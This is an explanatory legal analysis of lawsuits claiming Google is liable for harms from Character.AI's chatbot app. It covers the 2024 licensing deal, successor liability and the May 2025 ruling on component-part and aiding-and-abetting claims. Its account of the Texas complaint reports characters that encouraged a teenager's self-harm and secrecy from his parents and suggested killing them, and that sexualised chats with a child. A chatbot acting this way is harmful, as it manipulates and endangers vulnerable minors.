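On 22 May 2025, the day after the court filed Conway's order, *Google faces antitrust investigation over deal for AI-fueled chatbots* (Sisco, 2025) reported that the Justice Department was examining whether Google had structured the deal to avoid formal merger review. Officials had recently told Google about the inquiry, according to unnamed people with knowledge of it. *DOJ Opens Antitrust Probe of Google's AI Partnership with Character.AI* (PYMNTS, 2025) described it as an early-stage civil investigation. Schottenfels said that Google was always happy to answer regulators' questions.

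No lawsuit, settlement or finding from this inquiry had become public by early December 2026. Antitrust investigations often end without an announcement, so officials may have dropped the matter or may still be working on it.

Even a finding against Google would not have made it liable for Setzer's death, because merger review is about competition and the usual penalty for failing to file is a fine for each day of the violation. But whether Google had in substance bought the company matters to the families as well as to the inquiry.

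### Who inherits a company's debts

A company's debts include what it owes to people it has injured, even if they have not yet sued. The legal form of a deal largely determines who owes that money afterward.

| Form of the deal | What the larger company gets | Who owes the smaller company's old debts |
|---|---|---|
| Merger | The whole company, which becomes part of the larger one | The company that survives the merger |
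| Share purchase | Ownership of the company, which continues to exist | The smaller company. Its new owner normally risks only what it paid |
| Asset purchase | The property it chooses to buy, such as software or a brand | The seller, unless the buyer agrees to pay or an exception applies |
| Licence | Permission to use technology that stays with its owner | The owner of the technology |

Suppose a small company has property worth $5 million and owes $20 million to an injured customer. If a large company merges with it, the large company owes the full $20 million. If the large company instead buys all the property for $5 million, the small company has $5 million in cash, and the customer can normally recover no more than that.

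A shareholder can lose its protection if a court "pierces the corporate veil" and treats the company and its owner as one. Conway set out Florida's test in the May 2025 order when she considered whether her court had power over the two founders. The shareholder must have dominated the company so completely that the company had no independent existence, used it for a fraudulent or improper purpose, and injured the plaintiff by doing so. Garcia's lawyers alleged that Google would eventually gain "effective control" of the startup's technology. Controlling the technology falls well short of dominating the company, and Google did not own shares in it.

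### Successor liability

Successor liability makes the buyer of a business's assets pay the seller's debts in four situations: the buyer agreed to take on the debts, the sale was really a merger, the buyer is a mere continuation of the seller, or the sale was a fraud. Without these rules, owners could escape a business's debts by selling everything to a new company and running the same business under its name, leaving injured customers with claims against an empty company.

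The Florida Supreme Court adopted these exceptions in *Bernard v. Kee Manufacturing* (1982), a case about a lawn mower injury. The defendant had bought the original manufacturer's business and continued to make mowers under the same brand. The court still refused to hold it liable, so carrying on a similar business is not enough to make a buyer liable in Florida.

Google would first argue that these rules did not apply, because they cover companies that acquire all or most of another company's assets, and Google took only a licence. The plaintiffs' best reply would be that, according to press reports, Google paid $2.7 billion for a licence and some staff when the entire startup was worth $2.5 billion. A court that cared about the substance of the deal could reasonably ask whether Google had in effect bought the company.

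The answer is the app, which is why the exceptions fit Google's deal badly.

A buyer takes on the seller's debts if it agrees to do so in the contract, which is called express assumption. Some courts also infer an agreement from the buyer's conduct, such as paying the seller's old bills. The contract between Google and Character.AI is not public, and nothing in the official announcements suggests that Google accepted the startup's debts. Google might have promised to cover the founders' legal costs, as employers sometimes do for senior staff, but that would be separate from taking on the startup's debts.

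Under the de facto merger doctrine, a court can treat a sale as a merger if it had the same effect as one. Courts usually look at whether the seller's managers, staff and operations moved to the buyer, whether the seller's shareholders became shareholders of the buyer, whether the seller soon closed down, and whether the buyer took over the debts needed to keep the business going.

This exception has the most factual support, because the founders and much of the research team moved to Google. The rest of the evidence is against it. The investors reportedly received money, and no account of the deal mentions Google shares. Most of the staff stayed at Character.AI, which kept the app.

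The startup also lasted another 26 months. Bankruptcy filings described in *Character.ai loses $8m a month despite $2.5m in monthly ad sales* (Rijo, 2026) show that its monthly subscription revenue rose from about $0.6 million in January 2024 to $2.8 million in August 2026. Advertising, which the company introduced in mid-2025, brought in another $2.5 million that month. The company still had 86 full-time employees at the end of September 2026 (Rijo, 2026, *Character.ai loses 66 of its 86 staff to Disney*), not far below the 100 or so who stayed in 2024.

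These figures also weaken the allegation by Garcia's lawyers that Google left behind "a shell of a company". A shell in the usual legal sense has little or no business of its own. Character.AI had millions of users and was developing new sources of income, but in August 2026 it was losing $8 million to $9 million a month. The technology commentator M.G. Siegler argues that Google "gutted" it by taking Shazeer and several of his best people (Siegler, 2026, *A Couple Elephants in the Character.AI Bankruptcy Room*). Losing the founders and most of its ability to build models could have done lasting damage to the startup without turning it into a shell.

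The mere continuation exception covers a buyer that is really the seller under another name, with the same owners and managers. Google existed long before Character.AI and had its own shareholders and directors. Shazeer and De Freitas joined Google as employees, and Character.AI continued to run its own business.

Fraud can make a buyer liable for the seller's obligations if the purpose of the deal was to put the seller's property beyond the reach of the people it owed. A very low price is a common warning sign because it leaves the seller with little to pay them, but Google reportedly paid a very high price. No family had sued over a teenager's death or injury when the deal was announced, and Garcia filed the first such case 81 days later. Her lawyers suggested in the original complaint that the deal was meant to avoid antitrust scrutiny.

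The families have a better argument in how the money was distributed. If most of it went to the startup's investors, Character.AI may have kept much less than the headline price. A court would then need to know whether that was enough to run the business and pay likely claims. Public accounts do not include the amount it kept in August 2024. It had about $59.4 million in the bank when it filed for bankruptcy two years later, which makes it harder to argue that the deal had stripped it of cash. If the payments to investors had been improper, the more natural remedy would have been to recover money from those investors.

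California, where both companies are based, has a further exception for a buyer that continues the seller's product line. It would have been of little use against Google, because Google did not take over the Character.AI app.

On the public facts, Google probably did not inherit Character.AI's liabilities. The families therefore needed to show that Google was liable for its own actions, which made the dates important.

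### What the timing rules out

Setzer died on 28 February 2024, just over five months before the deal, so the deal cannot have caused his death, whether through the licence, the payment, the founders' return to Google or the loss of researchers who might have made the app safer. Siegler, although very critical of the deal, concedes that blaming it for the app's self-harm cases is probably unfair, because there were problems before the deal.

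The deal also cannot be the help that Google allegedly gave to the startup's wrongdoing in his case, because a defendant can only aid a wrongful act before the harm is complete. Even if Google learned about risks to teenagers while negotiating the licence in the summer of 2024, it learned too late to affect what happened to him.

Unlike the August 2024 licensing deal, the cloud contract was in place before Setzer died, for at least 294 of the 320 days between his first use of the app and his death. Plaintiffs who rely on the contract still have to show that supplying computers made Google responsible for what the startup did with them.

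Garcia's main theories did not depend on the deal. *Addiction Lawsuit Against Character AI Can Proceed*, by the law professor Eric Goldman, lists the allegations behind the claim that Google was a component part manufacturer. They are mostly about where the model came from and what Google contributed to its development. A component manufacturer supplies the maker of the finished product, but under the August 2024 licence Character.AI supplied technology to Google.

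### How the deal could still help the families

Garcia's lawyers could use the deal as evidence that the companies had been close all along. A jury that heard Google had paid billions for the startup's technology and rehired its founders might doubt that the two businesses were unrelated. It might also be more likely to believe the allegation that the two men were meant to develop the chatbot outside Google and later return.

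The August 2024 deal is weak evidence of how close Google and Character.AI were in 2022 or 2023, because companies often become close only when they make a large deal. If Google mainly wanted Shazeer back, the price also reflects his value as a researcher more than Google's interest in the app.

The deal matters more for the claim that Google benefited from users' data. Garcia's lawyers alleged that Character.AI followed a "closed-loop strategy", in which it trained a model, used it to run the chatbots and used data from those conversations for further training. Google then licensed the resulting models. If her son's messages were among the training data, they contributed in a very small way to the models Google licensed.

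That would support a claim for unjust enrichment, which lets a plaintiff recover a benefit that the defendant cannot fairly keep. Garcia would not have to show that the benefit caused her son's death, so it would not matter that Google received it afterwards. But one teenager's messages would have been a tiny part of the data, so she might recover only a small sum.

Access to the messages is a separate allegation. Training changes a model's parameters, and although a model can sometimes repeat passages it has learned, it can't be searched for users' conversations. The licence alone therefore doesn't show that Google could read what Setzer wrote. Garcia would need evidence that Character.AI had also given Google its chat records, or that Google had used its role as cloud provider to read them.

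The timing would help other plaintiffs, those harmed by the app after August 2024. They could argue that Google's payment helped keep the app running and that hiring away Character.AI's founders and researchers made it harder to fix. They could also cite The Information's reporting that employees had worried before the deal about the app's effects on children. Google could reply that the same founders and researchers were at the company while those problems developed, so it is far from certain that the app would have been safer if they had stayed.

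## October to December 2024: the first lawsuits name Google

By the autumn of 2024, newspaper reports and the companies' own announcements had made most of Google's ties to Character.AI public. Megan Garcia's lawyers used these ties to argue in her lawsuit that Google was responsible for the app. Seven weeks after she sued, two Texas families also sued, making the same argument at greater length. One of their children had still been using the app after the August 2024 deal.

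### The lawyers and the defendants

Two organisations represented Garcia. The Social Media Victims Law Center, a Seattle firm led by Matthew Bergman, uses product liability law against social media companies. The Tech Justice Law Project, directed by Meetali Jain, brings and supports cases against technology companies. The Center for Humane Technology, a non-profit, advised both. It researched the app's design and taught the lawyers how the technology worked, according to its *Litigation Case Study*.

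Garcia sued Google, Alphabet, Character.AI, the startup's two founders, and 50 unnamed "Does", placeholders for people her lawyers might identify later. The lawyers treated Google and Alphabet as one company throughout.

Character.AI, not Google, was the main target at first. In Tech Justice Law Project's press release announcing the case, *New Federal Lawsuit Reveals Character.AI Chatbot’s Predatory, Deceptive Practices*, Bergman and Jain talked only about Character.AI, while Garcia demanded accountability from Google as well.

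### The eight claims against Google

Garcia's original complaint contained eleven claims, eight of which covered Google. The other three were for negligence and named only Character.AI, although the lawyers' introduction described one of them as a claim against Google too.

| Claim | What the lawyers alleged | What they offered against Google in particular |
|---|---|---|
| Strict liability, failure to warn | Nobody warned children or parents of the app's dangers, and Garcia would have kept her son off it if she had known | Google knew the risks from its own work on chatbots |
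| Strict liability, defective design | The app imitated people, learned from toxic text and lacked safeguards for minors | Google helped to fund and design the app but would not develop it under its own name |
| Intentional infliction of emotional distress | The defendants recklessly collected children's data and trained the model on it | Google supported a technology it knew to be dangerous |
| Wrongful death | The defendants' wrongs caused Setzer's death | Nothing separate, since this depends on the other claims |
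| Survivor action | Setzer's estate can pursue the claims he would have had | Nothing separate |
| Unjust enrichment | The defendants kept the benefit of his subscription fees and messages | Google licensed models developed with users' data |
| Deceptive and unfair trade practices | Characters claimed to be real people and qualified therapists | Nothing specific |
| Loss of consortium | Garcia lost her son's companionship | Nothing separate |

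The case against Google therefore depended mainly on the two product claims. To show that a safer design was possible, the lawyers suggested limiting the app to adults, using the paid subscription as an age check, adding parental controls and removing the human mannerisms. Those choices were up to whoever ran the app, so the list was evidence only against Character.AI unless Google had helped design the app or supplied a defective part.

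Two of the lawyers' reasons for calling the app dangerous concerned Google. They said that Google's AI policies had kept it from developing the product under its own name, and that Blake Lemoine, an engineer Google had fired, had claimed that similar technology had become sentient. Lemoine's belief shows how convincing a chatbot can be, but it is weak evidence of a defect in an app he had not worked on.

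The unjust enrichment claim was mostly about Character.AI, which had collected Setzer's fees, but its proposed remedies could also have affected Google. The lawyers wanted the startup to disclose every business it had shared minors' data with, which might have shown whether Google ever received users' conversations. They also asked for "algorithmic disgorgement", an order to delete models built with improperly obtained data, which might have covered models Google had just licensed.

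### The amended complaint of 9 November

Garcia's lawyers replaced the complaint within three weeks, partly because the original did not establish Google's citizenship. A federal court can generally hear a dispute under state law only if the plaintiff and the defendants are citizens of different states. Google LLC is a limited liability company, so for this purpose it has the citizenship of its owners. Law360's *Mother Details Jurisdiction In Suit Alleging Character.AI Led To Son’s Suicide* (2024) reports that the court said on its own initiative that it could not tell whether it had jurisdiction without that information, and that the lawyers supplied it along with the new complaint.

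The November version ran to 116 pages, up from 93, and its allegations about Google were more specific. In October the lawyers had called Google a "co-creator" of the app because of its alleged contributions to the design. In November they also alleged that the founders had first built the underlying model at Google, that they had begun work on the startup while still employed there, and that the app could not have existed without Google's chips. They also added a claim against Google for aiding and abetting.

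These changes gave the lawyers a better legal case. An investor can count as a manufacturer if it supplies a defective part of a company's product, but not just because it funds the company. Google's lawyers later counted eight claims against Google in the amended complaint, quoted in the May 2025 order. That is the same number as in October, but the claims probably differ because aiding and abetting was new.

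### How the lawyers joined the ties into one story

In the lawyers' account, Google judged the chatbot too risky for its own brand, let two engineers develop it elsewhere, supplied the computing power, and then took back the engineers and the technology. There is public evidence that Google refused to release the chatbot, sold computing power to the startup and made the August 2024 deal. The claim that Google meant the engineers to develop the chatbot outside the company is an inference, and the other events don't show a plan without it.

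The lawyers had newspaper reports as evidence of the refusal. They alleged on information and belief that Google was protecting its brand. They also wrote, without giving a source, that Google's internal research had "reported for years" that Character.AI's technology was too dangerous to launch. There they treated Google's chatbot and Character.AI's as the same technology, which they still had to prove. Even if the two were closely related, Google's opinion in 2021 may not have applied to the app Setzer used in 2023. Goldman later pointed out that Google might have believed that it or Character.AI had dealt with the original concern by then.

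The lawyers alleged that Google and the two founders "agreed and/or understood" that the founders would have to leave to get around Google's policies. An agreement would be strong evidence against Google, but an understanding could mean only that everyone knew Google would not release the chatbot. Many engineers who leave a cautious employer would have a similar understanding. The lawyers quoted Shazeer saying that he wanted to "maximally accelerate" the technology and, in October 2022, that he loved presenting language models "in a very raw form". Those views gave him enough reason to leave without any encouragement from Google.

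The computing contract is the best documented part of the story because both companies announced it. The lawyers wrote that the partnership increased Google's revenue, as sales to any cloud customer would, but also that Google had invested hundreds of millions of dollars in cash and computing services. Both could be true if Character.AI spent Google's investment on Google's computers. Google would then have been more than an ordinary supplier, but it still might have had no say in the app's design. The lawyers alleged, again on information and belief, that Google was "instrumental" in the design and marketing.

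In *A.F. v. Character Technologies*, the Texas lawyers took the price of the August 2024 deal from a better source than the press, Alphabet's quarterly report to the US securities regulator. They cited it for the $2.7 billion in cash and for "another $410 million" in intangible assets. The second figure may be part of the first, because companies usually divide a purchase price among the things they bought. The lawyers put Shazeer's own share at between $750 million and $1 billion. That is 30% to 40% of the startup's reported $2.5 billion buyout value, which matches the shareholding they gave him. Elsewhere in the same complaint they called him a majority shareholder, which contradicts those percentages.

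The lawyers then alleged, on information and belief, that Google would build Character.AI's model into Gemini and might launch its own companion chatbot. They also believed that Google's 18 months of funding for the startup was really a "wind down period". Google later denied using the startup's models in its products. Character.AI was still operating in February 2026, 18 months after the deal, and filed for bankruptcy that October.

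### The Texas case

On 9 December 2024 the same two organisations sued the same five defendants in federal court in Marshall, Texas, on behalf of two families identified only by initials. The lawyers asked the court to take Character.AI offline until the defendants could show that they had fixed it. As in Florida, the allegations never went before a jury.

J.F. was a 17-year-old boy with autism who started using the app in about April 2023, at age 15. According to the complaint, he stopped talking almost entirely, lost 20 pounds in a few months and had panic attacks when he tried to leave the house. When his mother took his phone in October 2023, he punched, kicked and bit her. She found the app about a week later. One character had introduced him to self-harm, and others blamed his parents for it or persuaded him not to tell them. One reply suggested that killing his parents might be a reasonable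 response to limits on his screen time. J.F. had injured himself by then. The lawyers acknowledged that the replies were inconsistent, and that one character had asked him to promise not to hurt himself again and to call a hotline first.

His parents had set his device to block apps rated above 12+, but Character.AI was rated 12+ until July 2024, so the block didn't stop it. This links the rating to the harm more directly than in Setzer's case. The evidence is useful against Character.AI, which the lawyers accused of misleading Apple, but it does little to implicate Google because the rating and the controls were Apple's.

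B.R., an 11-year-old girl, had downloaded the app at nine, presumably by giving a false age. The lawyers alleged that it repeatedly exposed her to sexual conversations and that she developed sexualised behaviour too early. Her mother discovered the app in October 2024, after almost two years. Google had licensed the technology and rehired the founders roughly two months before that discovery, while B.R. was still using the app, so the deal could matter to her claims in a way it could not to Setzer's or J.F.'s.

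### What the Texas lawyers added about Google

The Texas complaint included a claim of aiding and abetting from the start. The lawyers alleged that Google knew the founders intended to launch a defective product and "experiment on American kids", and helped them anyway. They also claimed that Google kept its distance from the product to limit its own risk until the startup became a valuable investment.

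The plaintiffs' strongest allegation was that Google, together with the founders, "directed and controlled" the app's design and helped decide to put engagement ahead of safety. If true, this would have made Google directly responsible, and the plaintiffs would not have needed to prove that it had supplied a part or helped somebody else. Their lawyers stated the allegation as fact but cited no document, meeting or witness. It is also hard to reconcile with the claim that Google was keeping its distance, although plaintiffs may plead alternative versions of events.

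Other additions were about Google's attitude to AI in general. The lawyers cited a *New York Times* report that Kent Walker, a senior Google executive, had told an internal review council to "fast-track AI projects". They also mentioned El Mahdi El Mhamdi, a researcher who resigned in 2022 after Google refused to let him publish a critical paper. These reports suggest that Google was becoming less cautious with its own AI, but they don't show what it knew about Character.AI.

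Some allegations concerned the app itself. The lawyers alleged, on information and belief, that by late 2022 Google regarded Character.AI as a leader in the field and had endorsed its decision to let users experiment without adequate safeguards. They also alleged that Google knew the app appealed to teenagers and had compared its ability to hold their attention with that of social media. Internal emails or reports, if they existed, could have proved this. They would have been far better evidence of Google's knowledge than research on LaMDA, because they would have concerned the product the children used.

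### Google's denial and the first outside opinions

Fortune reported in March 2025 that Google had denied early on that it helped develop Character.AI's products. That month, Google spokesperson José Castañeda told Bloomberg that the companies were separate and unrelated. A Character.AI spokeswoman said there was "no ongoing relationship" between them, according to Insurance Journal. But Google held a licence to the startup's technology.

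Google's denial of any role in the model addressed the claim that it had supplied a defective part. Its argument that it and Character.AI were separate companies was a weaker answer to the aiding and abetting claim, which assumes that one party helped another.

Lawyers outside the case doubted that it would succeed against Google. Sheila Leunig, who advises AI startups and investors, told Bloomberg that Garcia's lawyers would have to show that Google was actually running Character.AI and had made business decisions that led to the death. Garcia's claims did not require that much, because a parts supplier or someone who aids a wrongdoer can be liable without running the other company. Leunig's standard is closer to what the Texas lawyers would have needed to prove their allegation that Google controlled the design.

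Jain argued that large technology companies were "boosting" AI startups without putting their own brands on the products. The arrangement is common in the industry, but a court would still need a reason to hold a particular backer liable for a particular injury. Matt Wansley, a professor at Cardozo School of Law, thought that would be hard. "It's tricky because, what would the connection be?" he said. Garcia's lawyers had by then proposed two connections, a model first built at Google and the chips that ran it. The model would have been the stronger connection, but the lawyers' public evidence was about the chips.

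## January to May 2025: Google asks to be dropped and the judge refuses

On 24 January 2025 the defendants in the Garcia case filed motions to dismiss, including a joint motion from Google and Alphabet. According to Law360's *AI Chatbot Is A Product, Outputs Not Protected Speech, Mother Contends* (2025), the two companies argued that Google had no role in Setzer's death and that Character.AI was an entirely separate company. They also said that Google had no control over the startup and no knowledge of its AI, and that Garcia could not keep them in the case with broad statements about Google contributing resources.

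Garcia's lawyers responded on 21 March, repeating their claim that Google had used the startup to develop a product too risky for its own brand. They added that Google had been falling behind in AI. Google had described its dealings with the startup as arm's-length contracts, meaning that each company had negotiated independently in its own interests. The lawyers replied that this was a disputed fact, which Google could argue at trial.

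Conway held a hearing on 28 April and signed the 49-page order on 20 May, letting every claim but one go forward. She had heard no witnesses and made no findings of fact. When she described Google as contributing technology to the app, for example, she was repeating an allegation she had to assume was true.

### One complaint for all the defendants

Google's lawyers objected first to how Garcia's lawyers had written the amended complaint. Courts can reject a "shotgun pleading", a complaint so jumbled that a defendant cannot tell what it is accused of. Five of the eight claims against Google referred to the defendants as a single entity. Garcia's lawyers replied that the facts they alleged were specific to each defendant, and that separate claims were unnecessary because the defendants had all worked together on the app's design and marketing.

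Conway wrote in the May 2025 order that the complaint was "not a model of clarity" but gave each defendant adequate notice. Plaintiffs may group defendants together if they allege that all of them are responsible for the same conduct. The grouping helped Garcia elsewhere in the ruling, where Conway wrote about what "Defendants" had done without considering Google separately.

Garcia's lawyers had told Conway at the hearing that they wanted to drop Alphabet. Conway dismissed the claims against Alphabet without prejudice, meaning Garcia could sue it again. Google LLC, the company that runs Google's business, remained a defendant.

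### Google as the maker of a component part

Google's lawyers argued that Garcia had not identified any proprietary Google component in Character.AI or shown that Google played a substantial role in building one into the app. Her lawyers replied that Google had helped so much that it was a co-manufacturer.

The test comes from section 5 of the *Restatement (Third) of Torts: Products Liability*, a summary of the law that the American Law Institute wrote to guide courts. A company that supplies a part can be liable for harm from the finished product in two situations:

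- The part is defective in itself, and that defect causes the harm.
- The supplier substantially participates in integrating the part into the product's design, the integration makes the product defective, and the product's defect causes the harm.

*Kohler Co. v. Marcotte* (2005), from Florida's District Court of Appeal, is a simple example of a supplier that escaped liability. A seven-year-old boy permanently injured his hand on the rotating screen of a riding mower's engine. Kohler had made the engine, but Magic Circle had designed the mower and decided that the screen needed no guard. The jury put 75% of the blame on Kohler, but the appeal court overturned the verdict. The engine worked as Kohler intended. Kohler had checked only that the engine had enough power and cooling for the mower, and had not reviewed the mower for safety or helped install the engine.

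Conway began with the allegation that the model behind Character.AI was "invented and initially built at Google". She wrote in the May 2025 order that if this meant only that the startup used technology similar to LaMDA, which Google had made public, Google had not supplied a component. She cited *Levine v. Wyeth* (2010), in which a generic drug maker had copied the wording of another company's label and the judge refused to treat the label as a component supplied by that company.

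But Garcia had also alleged that Google contributed "intellectual property" and AI technology to the app's design, and that the startup developed the app "on Google's architecture". Conway accepted this as an allegation that Google had supplied a part of the app. She relied on the cloud contract for the claim that Google had also helped to integrate that part. Garcia had alleged that the startup needed Google's infrastructure to build and maintain its products, and that there would have been no product without Google's chips. Conway found this involvement considerable enough to support the claim that Google had helped to integrate "its models" into the app.

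Conway described the defect as the language model's human-like nature. Garcia alleged that it led her son to read too much meaning into text that nobody was accountable for, and that this caused his death.

This reasoning combines two things Google might have supplied, a model and chips. A Google model could have carried the alleged defect into the app, but Garcia had given no details of how Google helped to integrate one. Google's supply of chips is much better documented, but chips do not make a chatbot seem human. The same chips could run one that reminded users every few minutes that it was a machine. To win at trial on the theory Conway described, Garcia would have needed evidence that Google supplied a model or something close to one.

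"Architecture" is also ambiguous, since it could mean Google's computers or the transformer design that Google researchers had published in 2017. If it meant the transformer, Conway's own point about public technology would count against the allegation.

According to the Florida Bar Journal's *The Buck Stops Here*, a supplier probably participates substantially if it designs the part for a particular use in the finished product, helps modify the product so that the part fits, or chooses the part that best meets the product's specifications. Google's cloud engineers may have advised Character.AI on which chips to rent, which would resemble choosing the part, but only for the chips.

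Conway contrasted Google with the defendant in *Bearint v. Johnson Controls*, a 2006 decision from her own court. Johnson Controls had worked with Saturn to design seats for its 1995 cars. The court held that this was not substantial participation, because most components are meant to work inside a finished product and their makers naturally consult the company that assembles it.

*Bearint* is a difficult precedent for Garcia because the seat maker had worked with Saturn on the part at issue, while the public evidence about Google is that it rented out computers. Conway answered that Google's alleged involvement was greater, since the app could not have existed without it. But a car cannot be sold without seats either, and a company can supply an essential part without helping to design the whole product. Conway could distinguish *Bearint* more easily because she was assuming that Google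 had also contributed technology to the app's design.

It is also unclear how far section 5 applies in Florida. Conway took the test from a 2002 state appeal decision, *Scheman-Gonzalez v. Saber Manufacturing*. In *Aubin v. Union Carbide Corporation* (2015), the Florida Supreme Court disapproved of *Kohler* "as to the adoption of the Third Restatement". The court mainly objected to the *Restatement*'s definition of a defective design, which requires the plaintiff to prove that a reasonable alternative existed. It preferred to ask whether a product was as safe as an ordinary consumer would expect. Conway did not discuss *Kohler* or *Aubin* in her ruling on component parts.

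*Aubin* also helps Garcia because it shows that a supplier can be liable in Florida without controlling the finished product, if what it supplied was itself dangerous. Union Carbide sold processed asbestos to companies that used it in joint compounds and ceiling sprays. It had no part in formulating, packaging or selling those products, but a jury still found it 46.25% responsible for a construction supervisor's cancer, and the Florida Supreme Court reinstated a judgment of more than $6.6 million against it. Garcia could make the same argument about a language model, but she would first have to prove that Google supplied it.

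Goldman asked whether any company that lets others build on its models could now be strictly liable for harm from somebody else's app. He predicted that such companies would respond by offering only their own products, though he acknowledged that he was not an expert on product liability. Conway did not go as far as Goldman feared, because a plaintiff must still prove a defect and show that it caused the harm. His concern is strongest where the model itself is defective, because its maker could then be liable even if it was careful and had no say in the app.

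Matthew Bergman, one of Garcia's lawyers, also read the ruling broadly. He called it historic that Google could be liable as a parts manufacturer "for supplying the digital infrastructure that powered Character.AI", as quoted in Law360's *Google, Character.AI Can't Escape Suit Over Teen's Suicide* (2025). Conway treated the infrastructure as a sign that Google had helped to integrate technology it had allegedly contributed. She did not decide whether Google could be liable if it had supplied only the infrastructure.

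### Aiding and abetting: what Google knew

A plaintiff who alleges aiding and abetting in Florida must prove that someone else committed a wrong, that the defendant knew about it, and that the defendant substantially helped commit it. Google's lawyers disputed the last two points.

They also pointed out that Garcia had not cited any case in which a court applied this theory to product liability. They argued that because a company can be strictly liable for a defective product without knowing about the defect, it made no sense to hold a helper liable for knowing about it. Conway rejected this argument in a footnote to the May 2025 order. She reasoned that the manufacturer's knowledge may be irrelevant to its own liability, but a plaintiff can still prove that the helper knew the product was defective. Her reasoning is logical, although she supported it with a comment in an older *Restatement*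 and cited no case in which a plaintiff had won that way.

The helper must have actual knowledge. It is not enough that a careful company would have known, or that the defendant was reckless in not finding out. Several of the cases Conway cited are about banks whose customers committed fraud. A bank that overlooks unusual transactions does not actually know about the fraud.

In *Perlman v. Wells Fargo* (2014), the plaintiff had more evidence. The bank's fraud investigator had looked into the accounts of a man running a Ponzi scheme, in which new investors' money pays earlier ones, and quickly concluded that there was unusual activity. An internal report also contained numerous entries about those accounts. A federal appeals court held that these allegations could support an inference that the bank knew about the scheme.

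Conway thought Garcia's case was similar. Garcia alleged that internal reports at Google had revealed LaMDA's defects, that several employees had researched the dangers, and that Character.AI had built its app on LaMDA. If this was true, Conway wrote in the May 2025 order, a jury could plausibly infer that Google actually knew Character.AI was distributing a defective product, and had not merely ignored warning signs.

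The comparison is weaker than it looks because Wells Fargo's investigator had examined the wrongdoer's own accounts, while Google's researchers had studied Google's own model before Character.AI had released anything. To find that Google had actual knowledge, a jury would have to accept that Character.AI used LaMDA or something very close to it, that Google knew this, and that Google knew the startup had not fixed the problem.

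Goldman thought this inference might not survive summary judgment, a later stage at which a judge ends a claim if no reasonable jury could find for the plaintiff on the evidence. Google could then present evidence of what it or Character.AI had done about the risks since 2021.

Discovery could also have helped Garcia. An email in which a Google employee described dangerous conversations on Character.AI would have been much closer to the evidence in *Perlman*. So would records confirming the reported warning from Google Play in early 2024, if the warning came before Setzer's death.

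### Aiding and abetting: how much Google helped

Conway used six factors from *Halberstam v. Welch*, a 1983 federal appeals decision, to decide whether Google's help was substantial. In that case, a burglar had killed a doctor who found him in the doctor's home. The court held the burglar's partner liable for the killing, although she was not there, because she had kept his accounts and helped him handle the proceeds of his burglaries for years. Conway mentioned the amount and duration of Google's help and its relationship with the startup. She did not go through all six factors, but both sides commented on them.

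| Factor | What Garcia could argue | What Google could answer |
|---|---|---|
| The wrongful act | Running a dangerous chatbot takes a great deal of computing | The danger came from the chatbot's design, which Character.AI controlled |
| Amount of help | The app could not have existed without Google's chips | Other cloud companies rented out similar chips |
| Presence | The app ran on Google's machines while Setzer used it | No Google employee is known to have helped run the app |
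| Relationship | The founders were former Google engineers, and Google had a financial interest in their company | The companies were separate, and Google did not own the startup |
| State of mind | Google knew the risks from LaMDA | Nothing public suggests that Google wanted anyone to come to harm |
| Duration | The cloud contract covered most of the time Setzer used the app | Cloud contracts normally last for months or years |

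Google's best precedent was the US Supreme Court's *Twitter, Inc. v. Taamneh* (2023). In 2017 a gunman acting for ISIS killed 39 people in an Istanbul nightclub. One victim's family sued Twitter, Facebook and Google, which owns YouTube, under a federal anti-terrorism law. The family argued that the companies had helped ISIS by letting it post content and recommending that content to users, and had not done enough to remove it.

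The Supreme Court ruled unanimously for the companies. ISIS had used services open to everyone, and the companies had given it no special treatment. Their recommendation systems worked the same way for all content. The family mostly complained that the companies had failed to act, and the Court said such a claim needs a strong showing of both help and knowledge, because otherwise any communications company could be liable for its customers' crimes.

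*Taamneh* interpreted a federal statute, but Conway also considered it in this Florida-law case because the Supreme Court had drawn on general principles of aiding and abetting. She distinguished it in her May 2025 order, writing that Google's cloud services were available only to "highly sophisticated parties", not the general public, and that Google had catered to Character.AI's specific needs. This distinction was essential to her ruling because routine business services do not count as substantial help.

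There are good reasons to treat the two cases differently. Twitter had no particular relationship with ISIS beyond letting it use the site, while Google had negotiated a contract with Character.AI, promoted the partnership and held a financial interest in the startup. Google's help was also more directly connected to the alleged wrong. Character.AI used Google's computers to run the app that Garcia said was defective, whereas the family in *Taamneh* did not claim that ISIS had used the platforms to plan the nightclub attack.

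Still, a service is not special just because only businesses buy it. Google also rented chips to other AI companies, and large customers routinely get help with their particular needs. If Character.AI received the same kind of service as other startups of its size, its contract with Google would look much more routine. Goldman named this as another issue where the facts could look quite different at summary judgment.

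Conway's emphasis on how much the startup needed Google is also open to challenge. In *Taamneh*, the Supreme Court criticised the lower court for focusing on how valuable the platforms were to ISIS when it should have asked whether the companies had consciously taken part in the attack. A company can supply something a business depends on without taking part in that business's wrongdoing.

The Supreme Court also rejected an argument based on advertising revenue. Google had allegedly approved ISIS videos for a program that shared this revenue with the people who posted them. The family had not said how much money was involved or what the videos contained, and a financial connection alone did not make Google's help substantial. Garcia could describe a much larger connection, but she would still have to explain how the money or computing power contributed to the wrong that harmed her son.

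The more substantial the help, the less evidence of knowledge a court may also need, and vice versa. The law firm Mayer Brown (2023) quoted the Supreme Court's comment that a court might more readily infer conscious participation if the help was "direct and extraordinary". This could matter a great deal to Garcia, whose evidence of Google's knowledge was mostly indirect. Conway considered knowledge and help separately and did not say whether Google's help was extraordinary enough to make up for weak evidence of its knowledge.

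### Duty of care and other claims against the defendants together

The defendants argued that they owed Setzer no duty of care. Florida law does not usually make one person responsible for preventing another's suicide unless they have taken custody of that person, as a hospital does with a patient. Garcia conceded that the defendants had no physical control over her son. Her lawyers relied instead on Character.AI's control over the app, but Conway said they had cited no authority for treating that as custody.

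Conway found a duty under Florida's general rule on foreseeable risks, which comes from *McCain v. Florida Power*, a 1992 Florida Supreme Court decision. She wrote in the May 2025 order that the defendants had created such a risk "by releasing Character A.I. to the public" and could control it.

This describes the startup much better than Google, which did not release the app. Conway cited many allegations that the defendants knew about the dangers, but she did not identify what Google could have done to control them. Garcia might have argued that Google could threaten to stop supplying computing power or to remove the app from its store. Either threat would have given Google influence over the startup, but not the ability to redesign the characters or add parental controls itself.

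It is also unclear how much this part of the ruling applied to Google. The negligence claims in Garcia's original complaint named only Character.AI. Conway did not say whether the amended claims covered Google, and the component part and aiding-and-abetting theories do not depend on the duty she found.

On the claim about missing warnings, the defendants argued that Garcia had not said that she usually monitored her son's technology or read the warnings that came with it. Conway knew of no rule that required Garcia to say so. It was enough for now that Garcia said she would have kept her son off the app if she had known of its dangers. The claim also raises the separate question of whether a parts supplier must warn the people who use the finished product. In *Kohler*, the Florida District Court of Appeal said that the duty to warn fell on the mower's manufacturer, whose design had created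 the hidden danger.

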